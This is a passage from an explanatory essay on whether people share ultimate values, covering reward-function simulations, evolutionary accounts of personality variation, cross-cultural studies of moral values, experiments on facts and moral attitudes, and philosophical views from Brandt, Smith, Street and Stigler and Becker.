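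Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. Some followed fitness directly, with one number for having just eaten and another for everything else. Many others did better, and this one did best:

| State of the agent | Added to fitness | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Just eaten, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Just eaten, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

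Being thirsty as well as hungry does not directly lower an agent's fitness, but this reward function gives it a slightly lower reward than being hungry alone. Agents that learned from it went back and forth between the water and the food. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way. The results depended heavily on the size of the penalty, and 0.04 worked best. Some other reward functions rewarded not being thirsty so much that the agents drank plenty but ate too rarely.

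In a second simulation, the agent had to open boxes to get food, but there was no food in the first half of its life. The best reward function made having one box half open less unpleasant for a hungry agent than having both shut. Agents with this reward function practised on empty boxes, which looks a lot like play, and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Agents with fitness-based rewards only began to learn then.

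Fitness explains why Singh and colleagues ended up with agents that disliked thirst and opened empty boxes, but the agents did not represent fitness or pursue it. People can know about fitness, but they could have acquired a taste for sugar, company or exploration in the same way, before anyone had heard of genes.

The best reward function also depends on the environment and on the agent's limits. If thirst did not interfere with eating, penalising thirst would only waste the agent's time. An agent that could work out in advance that it has to drink in order to eat might not need the penalty either. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues describe earlier work showing that a well-chosen reward function can partly make up for an agent's limited computing power. Similarly, some human motives may exist because our ancestors could not have worked out their benefits.

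These simulations concern what selection could favour, and don't establish what it did favour in people. Singh and colleagues decided what counted as fitness and tested every candidate on a list, whereas natural selection can act only on variants that happen to arise. But the simulations illustrate how a shared evolutionary cause could produce a shared reward system and leave room for learning. For example, agents that dislike thirst equally learn different routes because the water is in different places.

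### The argument for a universal human nature

Whether people share a reward function depends partly on how much their genes can differ. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue that people inherit nearly the same psychological mechanisms despite their genetic differences.

The argument starts from the complexity of mental mechanisms. Suppose people have a mechanism for sexual jealousy that detects signs of infidelity, gauges how serious they are and prepares a response. Its parts have to fit together like those of a car engine, so a drastic change to one could stop the whole mechanism from working. Building such a mechanism takes many genes, perhaps hundreds.

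Sexual reproduction then reshuffles the genes, because each child gets a random half of each parent's genes. Suppose the mechanism needs particular versions of 50 genes, and having one version doesn't make a person more likely to have another. If 90% of people have each version, only about 0.5% have all 50 (0.9⁵⁰), but if 99% have each version, about 61% do (0.99⁵⁰). So a complex mechanism can be common only if nearly everyone has nearly all the genes for it.

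A species can contain more than one coordinated design, such as male and female, or the workers and queens of an ant colony. But members of each type carry almost all the genes for both designs. In humans, a genetic switch on the Y chromosome selects between male and female development. In ants, diet determines whether a female becomes a worker or a queen. Tooby and Cosmides expect most alternative personalities to depend on circumstances, as ant castes and evoked culture do, because a temperament fixed at conception might not suit the conditions a person meets.

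Most inherited psychological differences should therefore come from different settings of the same mechanisms. For example, everyone might have the same mechanism for aggression, but it would be triggered more easily in some people than in others.

Tooby and Cosmides think people differ genetically as much as they do mainly because of disease. Parasites evolve much faster than people and adapt to the proteins they meet most often, so people with rare proteins have an advantage. They compare people to three houses with the same layout, one each of wood, brick and stone. The occupants would hardly notice the difference, but termites from the wooden house couldn't eat the other two. Variation in proteins would also affect the brain in many small ways, so people would differ in tastes, talents and tempers as a side effect.

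The argument that complex machinery is nearly universal is convincing. It also applies to innate rewards, at least those that need complicated circuits to recognise things such as a friendly face. Tooby and Cosmides call the remaining differences minor compared with the overall design, but those differences could matter a great deal to the people who have them. A man who gets angry much more easily than his brother may have a very different life, even though both have the same mechanism for aggression.

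### Why selection has not made everyone alike

Selection normally removes genetic variation, because better variants spread until everyone has them. Tooby and Cosmides therefore conclude that highly heritable traits are generally not adaptations. Nettle (2006) takes the opposite view in *The evolution of personality variation in humans and other animals*. Heritable variation is found in every species, even in traits that affect survival and reproduction, and each of the five main dimensions of human personality may involve a trade-off between advantages and disadvantages.

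Nettle (2005) found that extraversion, for example, has both benefits and costs. More extraverted people were more likely to go to hospital because of an accident or illness, and extraverted women were more likely to have children who lived with a step-parent. If the balance between costs and benefits varies across places and generations, selection will sometimes favour outgoing people and sometimes cautious people, and neither type will replace the other.

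A study of the Tsimane, who forage and farm in Bolivia, gives this idea mixed support. PsyPost's *UCSB anthropologist studies the evolutionary benefit of human personality traits* reports that the researchers found no sign that people with middling levels of extraversion or other traits had the most children. Higher levels went with higher reproductive success, which by itself should push everyone in the same direction. But the relationship varied by sex and region, as one would expect if selection fluctuates. The Tsimane may also now live in somewhat new conditions, so the results may not reflect the selection that shaped their ancestors.

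Selection can also preserve differences by favouring whichever type is rare. The standard example from game theory has two types, "hawks" who fight over a resource and "doves" who back down. Suppose the resource is worth 4 and losing a fight costs 10. Two hawks who meet have equal chances of winning and losing, so each gets (4 − 10) ÷ 2 = −3 on average. A hawk who meets a dove gets 4 and the dove gets 0. Two doves get 2 each. If 40% of the population are hawks, the averages are equal:

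hawks: 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2

doves: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

If hawks fell to 20% of the population, their average payoff would be 2.6 and the doves' would be 1.6, so hawks would spread again. But the same balance could also arise if everyone had identical genes and fought 40% of the time. Tooby and Cosmides accept that selection favoring rare types can maintain simple genetic differences, but doubt that it explains much of the heritable variation in personality.

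Nettle describes the variation in a population as a balance between mutation, which constantly adds variants, and selection, which removes them. In a simple model, the frequency of a harmful variant settles at about the mutation rate divided by the disadvantage to carriers. If a variant arises once in 100,000 copies of a gene and carriers have 1% fewer children, its frequency is 0.00001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.001. This is negligible for one gene, but if 1,000 genes affect a trait, the average person, with two copies of each, carries 2 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 2 such variants. About 14% of people would carry none, and another 14% four or more.

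People may also inherit different ways of responding to the same conditions. Nettle and Penke (2010), in *Personality*, recommend treating personality traits as "reaction norms", a biologist's term for how an individual would turn out in different environments. Joan and Peter might ask for help equally often among kind people, but after one harsh refusal, Peter might not ask again for a year, while Joan might ask again the next day.

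These researchers disagree about whether selection maintains inherited differences or has just not removed them. Either way, everyone is unlikely to have exactly the same reward system. People probably share the general design of their innate rewards but differ in how strong each one is, which fits the twin studies. However, most of this evidence concerns personality, and nobody in these studies measured innate rewards directly.

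### Can small differences in reward produce large differences in values?

In the thirst simulation, a few hundredths of a point on a scale from −1 to 1 made a large difference to how well an agent did. Small differences in reward could also lead people to live very differently when two ways of living are almost equally rewarding. Suppose an evening alone is worth 5 to both Joan and Peter, and an evening with family is worth 5.2 to Joan and 4.8 to Peter. If both learn these figures accurately and always choose the better option, Joan will spend every evening with her family and Peter will spend every evening alone.

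This exaggerates the effect, because people get tired of things. Suppose instead that each additional evening a week spent on either activity is worth 0.5 less than the one before. Joan would then do best spending four evenings with her family and three alone, and Peter would do best spending three with his family and four alone. The same innate difference now changes only one evening a week.

Other activities become more rewarding with practice, at least for a while. People who see a lot of their family get to know them better and have more to talk about, and people who spend evenings repairing cars get better at it. If these gains outweigh the boredom, a slight initial preference can grow, and conditioned reinforcement might then lead the person to value the favoured activity for its own sake. A small difference in innate reward could therefore contribute to a large difference in adult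 values. It would matter most for ways of life that take years to learn and can't be combined.

### Seven kinds of cooperation

Even if people's innate rewards differ in strength, evolution might have given them a common moral objective. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) propose that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation. They take these problems from game theory, which distinguishes games in which both sides can gain from zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Each problem has its own solution, so the theory predicts several moral values instead of one.

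The researchers looked for seven of these values in anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies around the world.

| Problem | Moral value | Societies where they found it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving resources to relatives | Helping one's family | 78% |
| Coordinating for mutual benefit | Loyalty to one's group | 73% |
| Exchanging favours without being cheated | Reciprocity, including revenge | 72% |
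| Settling a conflict by showing strength | Bravery | 53% |
| Settling a conflict by giving way | Respect for superiors | 58% |
| Dividing something in dispute | Fairness | 15% |
| Recognising who had something first | Respect for property | 90% |

They searched an archive of ethnographies for passages about ethics and norms, and found 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two authors read every paragraph and noted whether people regarded each kind of behaviour as good or bad. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then read the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three settled their disagreements by discussion.

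The final set contained 962 moral judgements, and 961 of them were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. In other passages, the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

A society may have held a value even if the study didn't find it there. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of the seven values (a correlation of 0.43), so some gaps probably reflect thin records. Fairness was rare partly because Curry and colleagues counted only cases in which people divided something to settle or prevent a dispute. The third reader had at first counted ordinary sharing too.

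The near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the coding rules made approval easy to find. Just mentioning "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as a favourable judgement, even though the phrase might have been the anthropologist's own. Still, if many societies despised bravery or thought it wrong to help relatives, 600,000 words should have contained some sign of it.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies by using a computer to count words. They and several colleagues listed words and phrases associated with keeping or breaking each of the seven rules, then expanded the lists using a database of related words. Two of them removed mistakes by hand, such as words related to "member" in the sense of male genitals rather than someone in a group. They again found most of the seven values in most societies, with minor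 variations between regions and ways of making a living.

This makes it less likely that the original 60 societies were unusual. But counting words is a crude way to tell what people approve of, and the new texts came from the same archive. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religion and morality in 15 cultures, warns that databases of coded ethnographies suffer from missing data and unrepresentative samples. Adding more societies from the same source does not fix these problems.

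People could also agree on the seven values and still disagree about which matter most. Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies ranked them differently. Societies seemed to differ, for example, over whether family came before the wider group and whether the duty to take revenge overrode keeping the peace. The theory is also limited to what people consider moral, which isn't everything they care about. Joan's loyalty fits on the list, but Peter's independence doesn't obviously belong to any of the seven.

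### An aim or a function?

The psychologist Paul Bloom, commenting on the 60-society study when it appeared, called the evidence original and important but objected that morality as cooperation "is not a psychological theory". It doesn't explain how people come to make moral judgements, or which parts of morality are innate and which are learned. Bloom also thought that morality covers more than cooperation. People everywhere care about how others treat the dead, and they condemn some sexual acts that have nothing to do with cooperating badly. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* similarly criticises the theory for neglecting disgust, which seems to influence judgements about purity.

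Another difficulty is that the theory can accommodate many apparent exceptions. Curry and colleagues predict that people will condemn a form of cooperation only when it gets in the way of a larger one, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. That prediction is sensible, but unless researchers can say in advance which form of cooperation is larger, they can explain almost any condemnation afterwards. Bloom asked what would count against the theory, and mentioned utilitarian friends who deny that family ties have special moral weight.

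How the theory of morality as cooperation bears on a shared objective depends on whether people aim at cooperation or their rules achieve it without that aim. Curry's popular writing suggests that people do aim at it. An article on ProSocial World (2018) claims that everyone agrees that promoting the common good is "the right thing to do". But Alfano and colleagues describe the theory as primarily about morality's function, which feelings, customs and institutions can all serve.

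The evidence fits the more modest claim, because it covers which behaviour people approve of but not their reasons for approving. Joan might visit her mother out of love, habit or fear of gossip, without thinking about cooperation. If cooperation were her ultimate aim, she should lose interest in the visits once she was convinced that they didn't help people work together. The 60-society study includes no test of this kind.

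A rule can also serve the same function everywhere and still give people conflicting aims. If Joan and Peter both follow the rule "help your family", Joan helps her relatives and Peter helps his, and the two families may be competing for the same house. Curry and colleagues count avenging a relative as a way of helping one's family, and going to war as a way of helping one's group. Two soldiers on opposite sides may be loyal and brave for the same evolutionary reasons while trying to defeat each other.

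## Would people who agreed on the facts agree in their values?

Two soldiers on opposite sides could agree on every fact about their war and still want different armies to win. If everyone had the same ultimate aim, such as preventing harm to anyone, they could disagree only about how to achieve it, and they should reach the same conclusions if they had the same information.

Suppose a man moves abroad and leaves his elderly father behind. Joan thinks there is an 80% chance that the father will suffer badly, and Peter thinks the chance is 20%. If both judge the move only by expected harm, and bad suffering counts as 10, its wrongness is 0.8 × 10 = 8 for Joan and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for Peter. Once they learn that the real chance is 50%, they both rate its wrongness at 5.

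Now suppose that Joan also thinks disloyalty is wrong in itself and adds 3 points for it, while Peter adds 1. They start at 11 and 3, and the same information brings them to 8 and 6. Their disagreement shrinks from 8 points to 2, but no further fact about the father's suffering would remove those 2 points.

### One moral concern or several?

The psychologist Kurt Gray argues that all moral judgement is about harm. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017) proposes that people intuitively compare an act with a template in which someone intentionally damages a vulnerable victim. The better the act fits, the more immoral it seems. According to *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics* (Gray and Pratt, 2024), people everywhere build their perceptions of harm from the same elements, including intention, causation and suffering, but culture affects where they see harm.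 For example, in *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, Gray suggests that an atheist without siblings may find talk of damaged souls and broken families insincere, while other people see real suffering there.

The main rival is moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed. It holds that people have at least five separate moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each supposedly evolved in response to a different problem, such as protecting children or avoiding disease, and upbringing and culture affect how much weight a person gives it. If the theory is right, people who agreed about who gets hurt could still disagree about what is wrong.

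People who agree on the facts and care about fairness can still disagree about what is fair. Suppose Joan and Peter earn £100 together, and both accept that Joan did 30% of the work. Someone who cares about equality would give her £50, while someone who cares about proportion would give her £30. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* describes a study of 25 populations in which support for moral values varied between cultures, and liberals valued care and equality more than conservatives did. However, all the participants were educated enough to complete an online survey.

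### Disagreeing about who is vulnerable

Gray's theory needs to explain why people who all care about harm have such different politics. In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues report twelve studies that trace the disagreement to assumptions about who is especially easy to harm or mistreat. Dolan (2026) describes most of these studies in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*.

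In one study, 400 people judged six scenarios, such as students burning an American flag and officials detaining illegal immigrants at the border. Participants' views of how vulnerable the flag or the immigrants were predicted their judgements better than their political orientation did. In another study, of 932 people, liberals saw the environment and marginalised groups as more vulnerable than conservatives did, and powerful people and the divine as less vulnerable. The same pattern appeared among 1,832 religious Americans.

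Even people at the political extremes mostly agreed on which groups were more vulnerable. Both sides rated transgender people and immigrants as more vulnerable than police officers and chief executives, but the far left saw a very large gap and the far right a smaller one.

The researchers also compared the two theories directly by asking 484 people about eight political issues. People's assumptions about vulnerability explained differences in opinion that the moral foundations did not, and they predicted opinions on the environment and marginalised groups much better. In a separate study, 186 people chose which of two charities would receive real money, and they tended to favour charities that helped the groups they considered vulnerable.

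People's beliefs about vulnerability can predict their moral judgements, but the judgements may have shaped the beliefs. Schein and Gray acknowledge that condemning an act also makes people see more harm in it. A patriot might call the flag vulnerable because he already hates to see it burn. It is also unclear what information could settle whether a flag or God can be harmed, so not all of these disagreements are factual in the ordinary sense.

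An experiment with 506 people gives better evidence about cause and effect. They read about a wealthy executive who refused to give money to a homeless person. The researchers randomly assigned some to write about how the executive might be vulnerable, and others to write about how the homeless person might be. Writing about the executive made people judge the refusal less harshly, and writing about the homeless person made them judge it more harshly. Thinking about vulnerability can therefore change a moral judgement. But the participants learned nothing new about either man's circumstances, so the exercise may have changed their sympathies rather than their beliefs.

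Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, one of the researchers, predicts that messages or education about a target's vulnerability could also meaningfully change people's judgements outside the laboratory (quoted in Manne, 2026). All of these studies took place in the United States, with mostly white participants.

People who agree about vulnerability might still disagree in their values. Two people could agree that closing a coal mine would hurt the miners and that keeping it open would hurt people with asthma, but disagree about whose harm should count for more. Caring about harm in general does not determine how to weigh one person's harm against another's.

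### Do liberals and conservatives judge actions differently?

Some of the moral divide between left and right may come from how psychologists measure it. The usual questionnaire asks people how relevant abstract considerations, such as respect for authority, are to their moral thinking. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2025) instead showed people two specific actions at a time and asked which was worse, such as a man lying about how many days he has taken off work or a man punishing his dog by leaving it out in the rain.

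The survey used 74 such actions, with 1,598 people in Britain and 2,375 in the United States. Blumenau and Lauderdale used the answers to estimate how severe each action seemed. Among people who called one of two actions worse, their model uses the gap in severity to calculate the probability that a person picked the first. The formula is the same kind that Maier and colleagues used for moral strategies. With a gap of 0, people split evenly. With a gap of 1, about 73% call the first action worse, and with a gap of 2, about 88% do.

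The researchers then estimated severity separately for different political groups. They also had 2,321 Americans compare pairs of abstract statements from the usual questionnaire. The table gives the correlations between the groups' estimates.

| What people compared | Left and right | Strongly left and strongly right |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, Britain | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Actions, United States | 0.91 | 0.82 |
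| Abstract statements, United States | 0.37 | 0.05 |

People who describe their principles very differently mostly agree about which actions are worse. For example, Joan and Peter might disagree about how important loyalty is in general but be equally appalled by a man who insults his wife in front of strangers.

These results fit neither theory well. Haidt and colleagues had predicted a much larger political difference. But people across the political spectrum judged degrading, apparently harmless acts about as severely as cruelty or cheating, which is surprising if they care only about harm. The survey also left out many of the issues on which people disagree most, because its actions were chosen to have no political content.

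Loyalty to a political side also affects the answers. Voelkel and Brandt (2019), in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, ran two experiments in which the questionnaire specified whether the people it asked about were liberal, conservative or moderate. When they were moderate, conservatives still gave more weight than liberals to the group of concerns that includes loyalty and authority. But when they were conservative, conservatives in the second experiment also gave more weight to care than liberals did. This suggests that the two sides have somewhat different moral concerns and that each cares more about its own members. Correcting people's factual beliefs would not necessarily change either of these differences.

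### Is impurity just another kind of harm?

Acts such as incest or drinking urine provide a better test. If people condemn these acts because they see them as harmful, they should judge them in the same way as other harmful acts.

Intentions seem to matter less when people judge impure acts than when they judge harmful ones. People blame someone much less for poisoning a colleague's coffee by accident than on purpose, but only slightly less for accidentally washing out their mouth with urine. Gray and others objected that the impure acts in such studies were also stranger and less serious than the harmful ones. Sweetman and McManus (2026) therefore repeated an experiment that had used more closely matched acts and had found no significant difference in how much intent mattered, in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*. In one pair of acts, someone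 leaving a crowded lift either breaks wind or presses the buttons for every floor.

With 234 participants, Sweetman and McManus found that intention still mattered less for impure acts than for harmful ones, but the difference was small. When they reanalysed the earlier experiment with a statistical method better suited to rating scales, its result also became significant. They think people may have separate mental systems for harm and purity, or a single system that works somewhat differently for each.

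The amount of wrongdoing also seems to matter less for impure acts than for harmful ones. Rottman and Young (2019) found that Americans judged larger or more frequent harms clearly worse than smaller or rarer ones, but distinguished much less between impure acts in this way. For example, starving a goat often is worse than starving it once, but having sex with a goat often may seem about as wrong as doing it once.

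Adetula, Forscher and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation of Harm and Purity Transgressions in Africans*, tested this with 783 people in Burkina Faso, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Tanzania. Participants rated 32 kinds of wrongdoing on a scale from 0 to 100. The amount of wrongdoing again affected ratings less for purity than for harm, by an estimated 4.6 points. When the team reanalysed the American data using stricter methods, the result of one of the two studies they set out to replicate was no longer significant, but the original studies together gave a difference of 7.7 points. The African participants lived in cities, so the result may not hold in rural areas.

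A defender of Gray's theory could say that people think a single impure act does all the damage, for instance by corrupting the soul. That is possible, but if harm can be any damage that someone perceives, it is hard to say what result would count against the theory.

We could instead tell people that an impure act hurt nobody. In a story by Haidt, two adult siblings, Julie and Mark, have sex once, use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Many people still call this wrong and have trouble explaining why. But *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) found that most participants did not really believe the siblings would come to no harm, so including a fact in a story doesn't ensure that people accept it.

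### What happens when people learn the facts

In other experiments, researchers give people true information about the real world and measure whether their attitudes change. Many Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. In *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019) report seven such experiments over 11 years, in which the correct figures made people's estimates more accurate but hardly changed their attitudes to immigration.

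The number of immigrants may not have been what bothered people. In *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?*, Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal (2020) also gave Americans statistics about what immigrants are like, including their unemployment and imprisonment rates. People's attitudes to legal immigrants improved, especially among those who started with more negative views, and the effect was still there a month later. In this case, part of what looked like a difference in values came from mistaken beliefs.

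*How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues, 2015) found a similar contrast in experiments that showed about 4,000 Americans information about incomes and taxes. Participants became much more likely to see inequality as a serious problem, but most of their views on taxes barely changed. However, support for the estate tax (a tax on inheritances) roughly doubled when people learned how few families pay it.

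The same fact can also affect people differently. In *Intergenerational Mobility and Preferences for Redistribution* (2018), Alesina, Stantcheva and Teso gave people in five Western countries pessimistic information about poor children's chances of becoming rich. Left-wing participants then supported more redistribution, but right-wing participants did not, even though they too became more pessimistic. The researchers suggest that people on the right may not trust the government to solve the problem. If so, the two sides still disagreed about a relevant fact, and their different responses need not reflect different values.

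Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) measured moral opinions more directly in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*. They assigned 1,332 university students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of the first group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is wrong, compared with 29% of the second. Campus receipts showed that the share of the first group's larger food purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while the second group's did not change. The class included arguments and discussion as well as facts, and the researchers could not tell which had made the difference.

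These experiments suggest that shared information can narrow moral disagreements when it corrects a belief that someone's attitude depends on. They can't establish whether full agreement on the facts would end these disagreements, because participants still differ in many other beliefs after any experiment. Someone who thinks everyone has the same aim can always attribute the remaining disagreement to those beliefs.

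### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Nobody can give people all the relevant facts, so philosophers have tried to work out what would happen if someone did. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt drew on the psychology of conditioning to answer this. He imagines a person who repeatedly calls all the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, without anyone praising, blaming or pressuring them. He calls this "cognitive psychotherapy", and considers a desire rational if it would survive the process and irrational otherwise.

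The process is supposed to work because people acquire many of their desires and aversions through association, and an association weakens when they repeatedly think of the thing without the reward or punishment that created the association. Suppose Peter values prestige at 10 only because his parents used to praise him for it. Under the simple update rule for learning from reward, with a learning rate of 0.2, each vivid reminder that prestige brings him nothing removes a fifth of the remaining value. After ten reminders, he values it at 10 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 1.1. If prestige also brings him some real enjoyment, worth 6, his desire for it survives and levels off at about 6.

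Brandt describes four kinds of desire that would tend to fade:

- Some depend on false beliefs. For example, a student might want to be a lawyer because she thinks that lawyers spend most of their time in court.
- Some come from other people's attitudes and not from any experience of the thing itself, as when a child learns to despise manual work from his parents' remarks.
- Some generalise from an untypical example. Peter may dislike asking for help because the first person he asked humiliated him.
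- Some are exaggerated because of early deprivation. A child who was often hungry may grow into an adult who can never have enough money.

This could resolve some disagreements. If Peter's independence came mostly from that one humiliation, it should weaken as he thinks about all the people who would gladly have helped him. But everyone goes through the process separately, and which desires survive depends on what each person finds rewarding. Brandt accepts that fully informed people could differ in how much they care about others. Some desires learned very early might also survive the process, and Brandt's definition would then count them as rational.

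The psychology is also less certain than Brandt needs it to be, since conditioned responses that have faded sometimes return. And most conditioning experiments exposed animals to real events, while cognitive psychotherapy relies on imagining events.

Allan Gibbard objects in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that picturing facts vividly can destroy sensible desires. Someone who kept imagining the other guests' digestive systems at work might lose all wish to dine in company, but that wouldn't make the wish irrational. David Velleman argues in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that there are many ways to represent the same fact vividly. Joan could learn about her mother's loneliness from a diary, a photograph or a table of how often the phone rang, and each might affect her differently. If so, the facts alone don't determine what she would end up wanting.

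### Would fully rational people converge?

Michael Smith makes a stronger claim in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He argues that what we have reason to do depends on what we would want if we were fully rational, which means having all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberating well. Good deliberation includes making our desires more coherent. For example, Joan might notice that she helps her parents and old friends because they depend on her, and then realise that an elderly neighbour depends on her too. Smith argues that when we talk about moral reasons, we assume that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. If they wouldn't, the kind of moral facts we think we are discussing would not exist.

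Smith's evidence that people would converge is that moral arguments have often led to agreement, for instance that slavery is wrong. Where disagreement persists, something such as unquestioning acceptance of religious authority may have distorted people's thinking.

This is some evidence, but people can also come to agree because their incentives change or because they copy one another. National averages on most World Values Survey questions have also moved apart since the 1980s. Smith could correctly reply that nobody in these surveys is close to fully rational, but then past agreements are little evidence of where full rationality would lead.

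Sharon Street argues that fully rational people who agreed on the facts could still have different values. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses an example from Gibbard, an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows all the facts, reasons flawlessly, and has no other desires that conflict with his cruelty. On Smith's view, Caligula must have made some mistake, since fully rational people would not want this. Street replies that he has made none, because what someone has reason to do follows from what that person already values, and nothing in the concept of valuing rules out cruelty. On her view, the rest of us would still have excellent reasons to stop him.

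Many people feel that Caligula must be missing something. Street suggests they feel this because they picture an ordinary cruel man. Such a man probably also wants friends, fears revenge or feels occasional pity, so he has reasons of his own to be kinder. A perfectly coherent Caligula would have none of these feelings and would hardly seem human.

The example is a convincing objection to the claim that reason alone would lead any two minds to the same values. It has less bearing on Joan and Peter, who already have a great deal in common. They might come to agree because they are both human, even if Caligula would not agree with them.

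*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposes that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and "had grown up farther together". The AI would act only where these improved wishes agreed. Yudkowsky hoped that they would agree often enough because people share the same complex mental machinery, as Tooby and Cosmides also argue. But people with the same machinery for learning can develop different values if their histories differ, so sharing it does not show that their improved wishes would agree.

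### The same arguments in a different order

Everyone who reflects on their values has to start from the values they already have, because they use those to decide which arguments are convincing. Joan will probably find an appeal to family duty more persuasive than Peter does. If each accepts only arguments that seem reasonable at the time, they could hear all the same arguments and end up further apart.

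Suppose we place people on a scale from 0, where independence always comes first, to 1, where loyalty always does. Joan and Peter both start at 0.5. One argument supports a position of 0.8, and another supports 0.2. Each person takes an argument seriously only if the position it supports is within 0.35 of their current one, and then moves halfway towards it.

Joan hears the argument for loyalty first and moves to 0.65. The argument for independence is now 0.45 away, so she dismisses it. Peter hears the argument for independence first, moves to 0.35, and dismisses the argument for loyalty. When they hear both arguments again, Joan moves to 0.725 and Peter to 0.275, and with further repetition they get close to 0.8 and 0.2. If they had taken every argument seriously, more repetition would have kept both moving back and forth over the same range.

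Real people are not this mechanical, but order does affect careful thinkers. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave professional philosophers and other people pairs of similar moral dilemmas in different orders. The order influenced the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, and they might use those principles to judge later cases.

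Someone who rejects this kind of path dependence can say that an ideal thinker would not be so easily swayed, because they would go back over earlier arguments and notice the effect of order. That would help with arguments, which people can reconsider as often as they like. It is harder with experiences, because nobody can raise a family, live alone for forty years, and then do both again in the opposite order.

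Experiences also change the person who has them. After years of caring for her parents, Joan might be unable to appreciate a life of travel as she would have at twenty. If she had travelled first, she might find caring for them unbearably dull. David Sobel considers a solution in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994): an idealised person could experience each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and remember them all at the end. Forgetting would stop one life from affecting how Joan experienced the next, but she would still need values to compare her memories, which leaves open where those values would come from.

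## Can all differences be redescribed as one objective in different circumstances?

After years of caring for her parents, Joan might get little out of travelling. We could say her values have changed. An economist might say instead that she wants the same things as Peter, but gets less from each trip because she has had no practice at travelling. If we could redescribe every difference in values this way, everyone would share one utility formula and choose differently only because their circumstances differ.

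### Tastes that turn out to be skills

When two people with the same budget buy different things, economists usually say that their tastes differ and leave it to psychologists to explain why. Stigler and Becker instead look for differences in prices and incomes. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains because they assume that tastes are stable and the same for everyone.

To make this work, they changed what the utility function is about. In the ordinary theory, people want the things they buy, such as concert tickets. In Stigler and Becker's version, people want more basic "commodities" that they produce for themselves:

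utility = U(Z₁, Z₂, …), where each Z = f(goods bought, time spent, skills)

One of these commodities is the appreciation of music. No shop sells it, but it has a "shadow price", the money and time a listener needs to produce one more unit. People can have the same utility function U and still differ in how much money and time they need to produce each commodity Z.

Suppose a listener has ten free hours a week. An hour of music gives her S units of appreciation, where S is her skill, and an hour of anything else gives her one unit of other enjoyment. Her utility is always √(appreciation) + √(other enjoyment). With these invented numbers, her best choices are:

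| Skill | Hours needed for one unit of appreciation | Hours spent on music | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 8 | 32 |

A beginner may go from two hours of music a week to eight as listening builds her skill. In Stigler and Becker's account, her taste for music stays the same, but she now needs less time to get the same enjoyment from it. They add that a beginner who thinks ahead would listen more than one who doesn't, because the early hours make later ones more rewarding. Education also builds this skill, and they use this to explain why educated people listen to more of the music that educated people like.

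Stigler and Becker treat heroin, by contrast, as a means of producing "euphoria" that becomes harder to produce with each use. Suppose a dose at first yields 5 units of euphoria, and the user takes two doses. Later a dose yields only 2 units, and the user takes four. The number of doses has doubled and euphoria has fallen from 10 units to 8, but the user's tastes haven't changed. Heroin use rises in this way only if demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that it falls little when the price rises.

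Their examples of things people seem to become addicted to include close contact with particular people, so they could explain Joan's attachment to her family in the same way, by saying that long practice has made her good at family life. Becker's *Accounting for Tastes* later treated past experiences as a stock of personal capital and social influences as a stock of social capital. A person's whole reinforcement history could then enter the formula as a circumstance.

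Stigler and Becker concede that nobody can prove their thesis directly. They defend it by pointing to the successful explanations it makes possible, and they treat the existing successes of economics as evidence for it. But in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* (1985), Rosenberg calls Becker's theory a "rearrangement" of the conventional one, because Becker admits that the conventional theory follows from it. If so, the successes of the conventional theory are no reason to think that everyone has the same tastes.

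### Putting the cause inside the thing preferred

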